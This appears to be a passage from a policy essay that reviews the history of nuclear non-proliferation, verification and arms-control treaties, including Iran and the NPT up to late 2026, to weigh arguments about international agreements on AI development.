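The main weakness of nuclear inspections was that inspectors checked the material a state had declared and had little power to look for anything else. This became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been working on a bomb with undeclared material and equipment, some of it at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can accept on top of their ordinary safeguards. A government that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors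 may visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is in force in more than 140 states, but not in Iran, which applied it voluntarily for some years.

### Kennedy's warning and the number today

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four then, and there are nine today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

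The gap between the 20 nuclear-armed states Kennedy warned of and today's nine is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and warning about what would happen if governments did nothing. Such forecasts also tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, many of which may never have wanted one enough to pay for it. Sweden had largely abandoned its weapons research by the time it signed. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which would have weakened their reasons for building a bomb even without a treaty.

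### The statistical evidence

Researchers have compared members with non-members to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a count of 13 such studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. All of them face a selection problem, because countries choose whether to join and those that don't want nuclear weapons have the least reason to refuse.

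Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they used observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar. If the matching works, the two groups wanted nuclear weapons about equally and differ mainly in membership. They estimated an annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons of 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

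The main criticism is that governments hide whether they want a bomb. CSIS imagines one country that never wanted nuclear weapons, another that wanted them but signed under pressure, and a third whose new leaders regret their predecessors' signature. The treaty restrains only the last two, but all three look the same in the data. Programmes are also secret and few have succeeded, so judging a few dates differently can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their finding, though it could more easily shrink the effect. The treaty probably did reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but the figure of six does not deserve much weight.

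Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the main effect of American sanctions has been to deter governments from starting nuclear programmes, although sanctions have a poor record of stopping programmes already under way. From the late 1970s, American legislation made the threat of sanctions credible, and governments that depended on the United States for trade or security never started because they had too much to lose. Those that did start were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the sanctions that Washington actually imposed tended to fail. Miller supports this with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

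His argument relies on programmes that never began, and there is little evidence of why they didn't. Countries that depend on Washington also tend to have American military protection, so they have less need for a bomb. More states were joining the NPT in the same years. Fear of sanctions is hard to separate statistically from these other influences, which is why the two case studies matter so much.

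### American law and American pressure

India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Until then, a buyer usually had to accept safeguards only on what it bought. Under the Act, an American company could not export a reactor or its fuel to a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state unless that state put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, including those it had built itself.

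The Act applied only to American exporters, but it set terms for foreign governments because the United States was a leading supplier of reactors and enriched fuel. It is therefore direct evidence against the stronger form of premise 1, that domestic rules cannot constrain foreigners.

A buyer with another supplier could escape those terms. India refused to open all its facilities to inspection, and in 1982 the United States agreed that France could take over fuel supplies for the reactors at Tarapur. The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, had begun to coordinate in the 1970s through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They did not jointly adopt the American condition until 1992, 14 years after it became US law, when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme prompted them to act.

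South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of the troops that protected his country. He planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned him that going ahead would endanger the two countries' security relationship and the financing for a power reactor. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French plant in 1976. Its scientists still did small undeclared experiments later, including one in 1982 that separated a tiny amount of plutonium, and the government admitted this only in 2004.

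The United States twice had to stop Taiwan's work toward a nuclear weapon. Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor that was well suited to making plutonium, and in 1976 and 1977 the United States forced it to give up reprocessing work. Taiwan secretly resumed the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence. The American government then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Inspections alone had not been enough, and without a spy the United States might have found out about the work much later.

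American diplomats first confronted South Korea and Taiwan before the 1978 Act, so the Act cannot have caused those retreats. The diplomats had leverage because both governments relied on the United States for nuclear fuel, money and defence against a hostile neighbour. According to Miller, legislation added a standing threat that other dependent governments could see in advance.

A government can also decline to carry out its threat. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme in 1979, then waived the restriction in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It stopped aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb.

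### Carter's halt to reprocessing

In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. He feared that trade in separated plutonium would put bomb material within reach of many countries, and he hoped that American restraint would encourage others to reconsider. He acknowledged that countries such as France, Britain and Japan had less energy of their own and said he would not impose his will on them.

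President Jimmy Carter's ban on commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel cost the United States very little, but its closest allies did not copy it. Britain approved a large new reprocessing plant at Sellafield in 1978 and opened it in 1994. France expanded its plant at La Hague, partly to serve foreign customers. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel that had come from the United States, and negotiated it within months so that it could open a plant at Tokai. It began building a much bigger one at Rokkasho in 1993. President Ronald Reagan lifted the American ban in 1981, but fresh uranium was cheap and no American company took up commercial reprocessing again.

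Pressure over exports worked better. France and West Germany agreed in 1976 and 1977 to sell no more reprocessing plants, and in 1978 France abandoned a contract to build one in Pakistan. France gave up some foreign sales but kept the domestic industry it wanted.

Carter's decision is the closest nuclear parallel to a Western country limiting its own AI in the hope that others will follow, and it supports the objection. Few countries have taken up commercial reprocessing since 1977, but the cost of the plants explains that at least as well as the American example does.

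### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors analysed traces from the plant and found signs that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, and suspended that decision a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

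The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006 and five more by September 2017.

North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty, and CSIS notes that no state has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is accurate but gives the treaty too much credit, since North Korea had separated some of its plutonium while it was a member, before its safeguards agreement came into force. Inspectors detected the cheating more than a decade before the first test, so verification largely worked. The response failed because the United States had little trade with North Korea to cut off, war would have exposed Seoul to North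 Korean artillery, and China, North Korea's main trading partner, did not want the regime to collapse.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered parts, many of which had ordinary industrial uses, from workshops and traders in countries including Malaysia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, and in December Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

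Export controls on established suppliers did not stop a network of small firms in countries with weak export laws from selling nuclear technology. The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce domestic laws against this kind of trade.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council then imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting for them.

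In July 2015 Iran made a deal with six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, that limited its civil nuclear programme far more tightly than the NPT does. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Iran also agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds. It applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. If it objected to a visit to a suspicious site, it had to give way within 24 days or be in breach of the deal. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended many of their sanctions.

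Negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal measured success by breakout time. A breakout is an attempt, open or secret, to gain a forbidden capability before others can respond. Iran's breakout time was how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb. American officials estimated this at two or three months before the deal and about a year under it.

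The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the deal's limits. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway in May 2018, complaining that its main limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles. He restored American sanctions, including secondary sanctions that drove European companies out of Iran. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. American officials later put the breakout time at a week or two, shorter than the IAEA's one-month detection goal.

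People usually find Premise 5 persuasive because they fear that an authoritarian state will cheat. Iran had hidden nuclear work before the 2015 nuclear deal and may have hidden some since, but the United States was the first to abandon the agreement. The Senate had not ratified the deal as a treaty, so one president could discard what another had negotiated. The Chinese government might reasonably ask for any agreement on AI to be more durable.

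### Iran since the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan later that month. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran also accused the IAEA of helping its attackers, which Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, "vigorously" rejected, according to Massoud's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (2025).

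Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but neither had put it into practice by late October. UN sanctions returned that autumn, after talks on restoring the 2015 deal failed. IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed, but not to the three enrichment plants.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors lost most of the access they had regained. In September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any measure. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his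 country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. Five days later, Grossi told his board that the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The newspaper also quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

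The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the first attacks. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities at 25 kg a bomb. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the stock remains at one site. Nobody outside Iran can say where all the rest is or whether it survived.

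Inspectors also know very little about a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. It also rightly notes that a failure to verify does not prove diversion.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of attempts to repair them. In that sense force achieved what sanctions had not, but it also ended most of the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had, and it gave Iranian politicians an argument for leaving the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman of the parliament's security committee, who said the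 treaty "has brought us no benefit" and added that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were debating withdrawal again in November. The security committee's chairman said on 23 November that exit bills were ready but that the decision belonged to the country's leadership, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.

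Any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iran would be only the second member to withdraw, and it could cite two wars as such events.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had failed too. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three consecutive conferences had never failed before.

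The United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats who asked not to be named told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that Iran refused to accept it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers added to the trouble by working together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames both the war and these powers' resistance.

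The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed from the drafts, including a promise of no first use and criticism of growing arsenals. They also removed a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, although Biden and Xi had affirmed that principle in 2024.

The failure is politically important, but it has no legal effect on the treaty or its members' obligations. Lee and Nacht argue in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that a treaty's effectiveness depends partly on its members wanting it to continue. Most NPT members evidently still do, since only North Korea has left. But many are losing patience with a bargain that they keep and the five nuclear-weapon states do not.

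### Why it worked where it did

Non-proliferation had the most success when four conditions held. The essential materials were scarce, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium come only from large, expensive plants. Few countries could supply those plants, so an American law or a private appeal to the French government could close off much of the market. The governments that gave up their programmes under pressure, such as South Korea's and Taiwan's, depended on a patron that could punish them. And the two superpowers agreed that no other country should have nuclear weapons.

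The failures came where some of these conditions were missing. Khan's network created new suppliers. North Korea and Iran had no American protection to lose, and the powers with more influence over them had other priorities.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to research that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, much as Beijing might see Amodei's proposed slowdown. The NPT became possible, according to the same research, only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states.

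China came to support non-proliferation later still. It denounced the NPT as a superpower monopoly in the 1960s and is widely believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. After joining the treaty in 1992, it gradually adopted the other members' view, and in 2006 it voted with Russia for UN sanctions on both North Korea and Iran. By 2026 China and Russia were voting against even sending the Security Council a report on Iran. They probably still don't want Iran to have a bomb, but they no longer want to help Washington prevent it.

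Russia and China were enforcing a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons that applied to other countries. The NPT does not limit the warheads of its five recognised nuclear powers, whose arsenals have been limited mainly by separate treaties between Washington and Moscow. By common outside estimates, China's arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, while China remained a member in good standing. A similar AI agreement might lead the United States and China to keep the most dangerous models away from Iran or terrorists, but it would give neither country a reason to slow its own AI development.

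## When rival powers have limited their own arms

Great powers have also accepted limits on their own germ weapons, nuclear tests and missiles. These cases are closer to what an AI agreement between the United States and China would require. In some of them one government stopped without waiting for its rival, while others took years of treaty negotiations between the two.

### Nixon and biological weapons

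On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. He extended the ban to toxins three months later. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. The United States lost little by the decision, because it could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons and its generals doubted that they could use germs reliably in battle. Nixon's advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

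Nixon (1969) also backed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, though he wanted its wording clarified "to assure that necessary safeguards are included". The final treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975 with almost no safeguards. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful purpose, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

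The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons by 1973, and its renunciation probably made the Biological Weapons Convention possible. Nearly 190 states have joined, and no government openly claims to have biological weapons. But the Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug-making organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. A plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so foreign satellite images did not prove a violation.

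Outsiders learned of the Soviet Union's cheating, which lasted most of two decades, through a leak and a defector. The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists thought that plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted it in 1992. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

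The American renunciation of biological weapons did not persuade even the people it might have influenced, and the treaty gave neither side a way to prove that it had stopped. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their abandoned facilities in December 1991.

### Bush, Gorbachev and tactical nuclear weapons

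In 1991, an American president again acted first. On 27 September, a month after hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would scrap its ground-launched tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, counts about 1,700 ground-launched warheads withdrawn from Europe and destroyed, and another 400 in the United States. Bush also took strategic bombers off alert. By the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert, according to Koch's 2012 case study of the same title.

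Bush asked the Soviet Union to follow, but was ready to carry out most of the cuts without it. Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts that matched most of Bush's and sometimes went further. Yeltsin confirmed them in January 1992 and specified their size, including a third of the tactical warheads at sea and half of those for air defence.

Koch reports that the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, estimate that the two countries together cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons, and say that no treaty has achieved as deep a reduction.

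Outsiders can't check the Russian part of that total. Both governments had promised to move some warheads into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft, but the Russians meant any store run by a particular department of the defence ministry, including stores at naval bases. Koch says Russia's progress reports became less and less informative and then stopped. In 2004 Russia said it had cut 75 per cent of Soviet tactical weapons, without saying how many there had been. If one unofficial estimate of 22,000 is right, about 5,500 were left.

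Six months after giving that figure, Russia said the promises no longer bound it. Sokov and Potter think it kept cutting anyway and probably finished two or three years later. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant". The method worked because Russia had no use for the weapons, and a critic can fairly say that this was the only reason it kept the promises.

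Both governments feared these warheads more than they valued them. Bush worried that the Soviet state would lose control of them as it broke up. Gorbachev shared this worry because an Azerbaijani nationalist movement had already tried to seize some. Gorbachev's speech also included cuts that his armed forces had already planned.

Gorbachev's communist government had also proposed a binding treaty on tactical weapons, with inspections to verify compliance. The United States, though a democracy, was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

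### Stopping nuclear tests

In his October 1991 speech, Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. He had tried this before, in August 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after about 18 months.

Bush was reluctant the second time too, but in 1992 Congress passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months, allowed a few more afterwards and banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. The United States held its last test in September 1992, and President Bill Clinton later extended the pause. China stopped testing in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty with the other nuclear powers that September.

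That treaty has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. American officials have accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both deny. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered new American tests, though his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions. So the halt is fragile, but it has lasted three decades with little to sustain it except each side's expectation that the others would resume testing if it did.

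### Why rivals matched some restraint and not the rest

| One side's restraint | The rival's response | Could outsiders see cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Signed a treaty and cheated on it | Hardly |
| Soviet halt to tests, 1985 | Went on testing | Yes, except for very small explosions |
| American cuts to tactical weapons, 1991 | Matched most of them | Only in part |
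| Soviet halt to tests, 1991 | Stopped a year later, after Congress intervened | Yes, except for very small explosions |

Visibility does not fully explain when rivals matched each other's restraint. The Reagan administration could see that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but it still wanted to test its own new warheads. By 1992 the Cold War was over, and Congress thought the tests no longer justified the political harm they caused. Rivals matched restraint when they had come to want less of the weapon themselves. Visibility mattered more for holding a side to a promise it wanted to break, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows.

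It also helped that the American test law allowed testing to resume if another country tested, so the country's security did not depend on Russian good faith. That makes the law closer to reciprocal restraint, which one side keeps only as long as the other does. By these standards, a Western slowdown in AI looks more like 1969 or 1985 than 1991, since Beijing still wants faster progress.

### How the missile treaties were checked

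The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits when neither would trust the other's word. In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty gave each side several ways to check the other's compliance.

- Data exchange: Each government told the other how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were, and reported changes.
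- On-site inspection: Teams visited the sites to confirm those figures, watched the other side destroy its missiles, and could return at short notice for 13 years.
- Factory monitoring: American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah.
- Satellites: Each side agreed not to interfere with the satellites the other used to watch it.

The Votkinsk plant assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but that looked the same from outside as the banned SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their neutron patterns differed, and the inspectors did not need to open either missile.

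The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I, signed in 1991) and New START (signed in 2010) covered long-range weapons. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and required both sides to share data from missile test flights. They cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph. Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads actually on it, while covers hid the warheads' design.

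| Treaty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| INF: intermediate-range missiles | Soviet Union 1,846, United States 846 | None on either side by 1991 |
| START I: warheads, by missile type | United States 10,563, Soviet Union 10,271 (1990) | United States 5,949, Russia 5,518 (2001) |
| New START: deployed warheads | United States 1,800, Russia 1,537 (2011) | United States 1,350, Russia 1,444 (2018) |

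The rows count different things, so their figures can't be added together. They also show that New START required very little of Russia, which was already below the limit of 1,550 when the treaty took effect. The treaty's main benefit was the information the two sides gained from 328 inspections and from exchanging more than 25,000 notices about their forces.

### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They say Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher, so that neither test alone looked like a violation. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United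 States of its own breaches, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. Its NATO allies accepted the evidence that Russia had violated the treaty, but Washington was also concerned about China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The United States tested a missile of that kind sixteen days after withdrawing.

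Eleven years passed between the first reported test and the American withdrawal from the INF treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research organisation, argues that such delays are typical because Washington is so keen to protect the arms control process that it keeps agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF case supports the complaint about slowness. But the treaty had by then removed almost 2,700 missiles, and Russia could have ignored a ban that was not in a treaty even more easily.

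New START was due to expire in February 2021. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that Joe Biden extended it for five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to new talks. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's data exchanges and inspections, and the United States then withheld its own data. The suspension followed the loss of the INF treaty and two others, on military overflights and conventional forces in Europe, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

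Russia said it would stay within New START's numerical limits. American officials later thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but without inspections they could not be sure. The treaty allowed only one extension and expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now limits the American or Russian nuclear arsenal.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump has wanted a three-way treaty that includes China since his first term. On 19 November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. He said they were "uniquely positioned" to discuss how to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

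Their joint declaration repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one. It promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but gave no date and mentioned no negotiations on cuts. Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Xi went further in principle, saying countries should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026)). China has said this for decades, and the position doesn't require it to do anything until the other two disarm.

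China says it refuses three-way limits with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In 2025 the United States and Russia each had more than 3,500 warheads available for use, against China's 600 or so, and this gap makes it hard to find a formula for limits. Washington has little reason to accept a common ceiling of 1,000, which would let China add about 400 warheads while the other two scrapped most of theirs. Beijing has little reason to accept a one-third cut by all three, which would leave China with about 400 warheads and the United States with over 2,300.

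China's need for secrecy is probably a second reason. A country with few missiles depends on its enemy not knowing where they all are, so a full data exchange would endanger China more than it endangered the Soviet Union.

### Why agreements are so rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though doing so would usually save them money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect its arms. They ask why governments refuse to do so.

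Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. Without a deal, the first state will arm, and the second may respond by arming too or by attacking. A deal saves both states the money they would have spent on this, and the second can use part of the saving to reward the first for complying, for instance with concessions in a dispute. The first state then compares what it would gain by complying with what it would gain by cheating.

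1. The gain from cheating is the chance that the secret programme succeeds, multiplied by what success would be worth, minus the cost of the programme.
2. The loss from cheating is the chance of exposure multiplied by the reward it would forfeit. Exposure comes either when the programme succeeds and the new weapon appears, or when the other side detects the attempt first. If *λ* is the chance of success and *τ* the chance of detection when the programme has not succeeded, the total is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

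Suppose a secret programme costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth 30 more than being punished, and the reward for compliance 10 more. The expected gain from cheating is then 5 (0.2 × 30 − 1). To deter it, the chance of exposure must be at least half, which requires a detection rate of at least 37.5 per cent. If success were worth 40, the required rate would rise to 62.5 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

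Inspections raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they may also show the watching state where its rival is weak. If the rival becomes too open, the watching state would do better to attack or out-arm it than to keep the deal. The maximum openness that avoids this is the security requirement. A deal is possible only if the minimum openness that deters cheating is no greater than this maximum. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

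If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible no matter how tempting the weapon was or how slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation as soon as it began, and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. The temptation to cheat is therefore not enough to support premise 5 of the objection, which also requires that nobody could detect cheating without exposing something else.

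The INF Treaty needed inspectors because satellites could not track small missiles on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials thought the Americans would use them to study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and secret factories. The later version allowed permanent monitoring at one plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Both governments judged the risk of undetected violations small enough to accept.

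Attempts to limit armies and air forces between the world wars failed. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. But a factory could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, so France would accept limits on aircraft only with inspections. Britain refused inspections, though it had nothing illegal to hide. Its navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned that, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

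Coe and Vaynman estimate that the rivalries they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but their theory explains some of these cases better than others. The physical problem of inspecting mobile missiles did not change much between 1983 and 1987. Besides the development of a clever sensor, Gorbachev came to power and his colleagues concluded that military secrecy was mostly hiding waste and incompetence. If leaders can decide that inspections are safe after all, politics explains part of what the theory attributes to the trade-off. Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger part in her separate work, which goes back to her 2014 doctoral thesis. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that leadership changes and unrest can make agreements possible.

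Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more basic criticism that verification matters only if rivals are willing in principle to strike a deal. Each side may prefer to hold out for better terms, as China seems to be doing on nuclear weapons. States that do negotiate also have different aims. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that American governments have used arms control to seek advantage over a rival as well as stability and disarmament. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. Their argument is less convincing when the government believes it will win the race outright, as many people in Washington now believe about AI.

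Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention although nobody could detect cheating. This also looks like a counterexample, but signing alone does not contradict the theory, under which an agreement counts as a deal only if both sides keep it. The theory is therefore a better guide to which agreements will last than to which ones governments will sign.

### Whether authoritarian states cheat more

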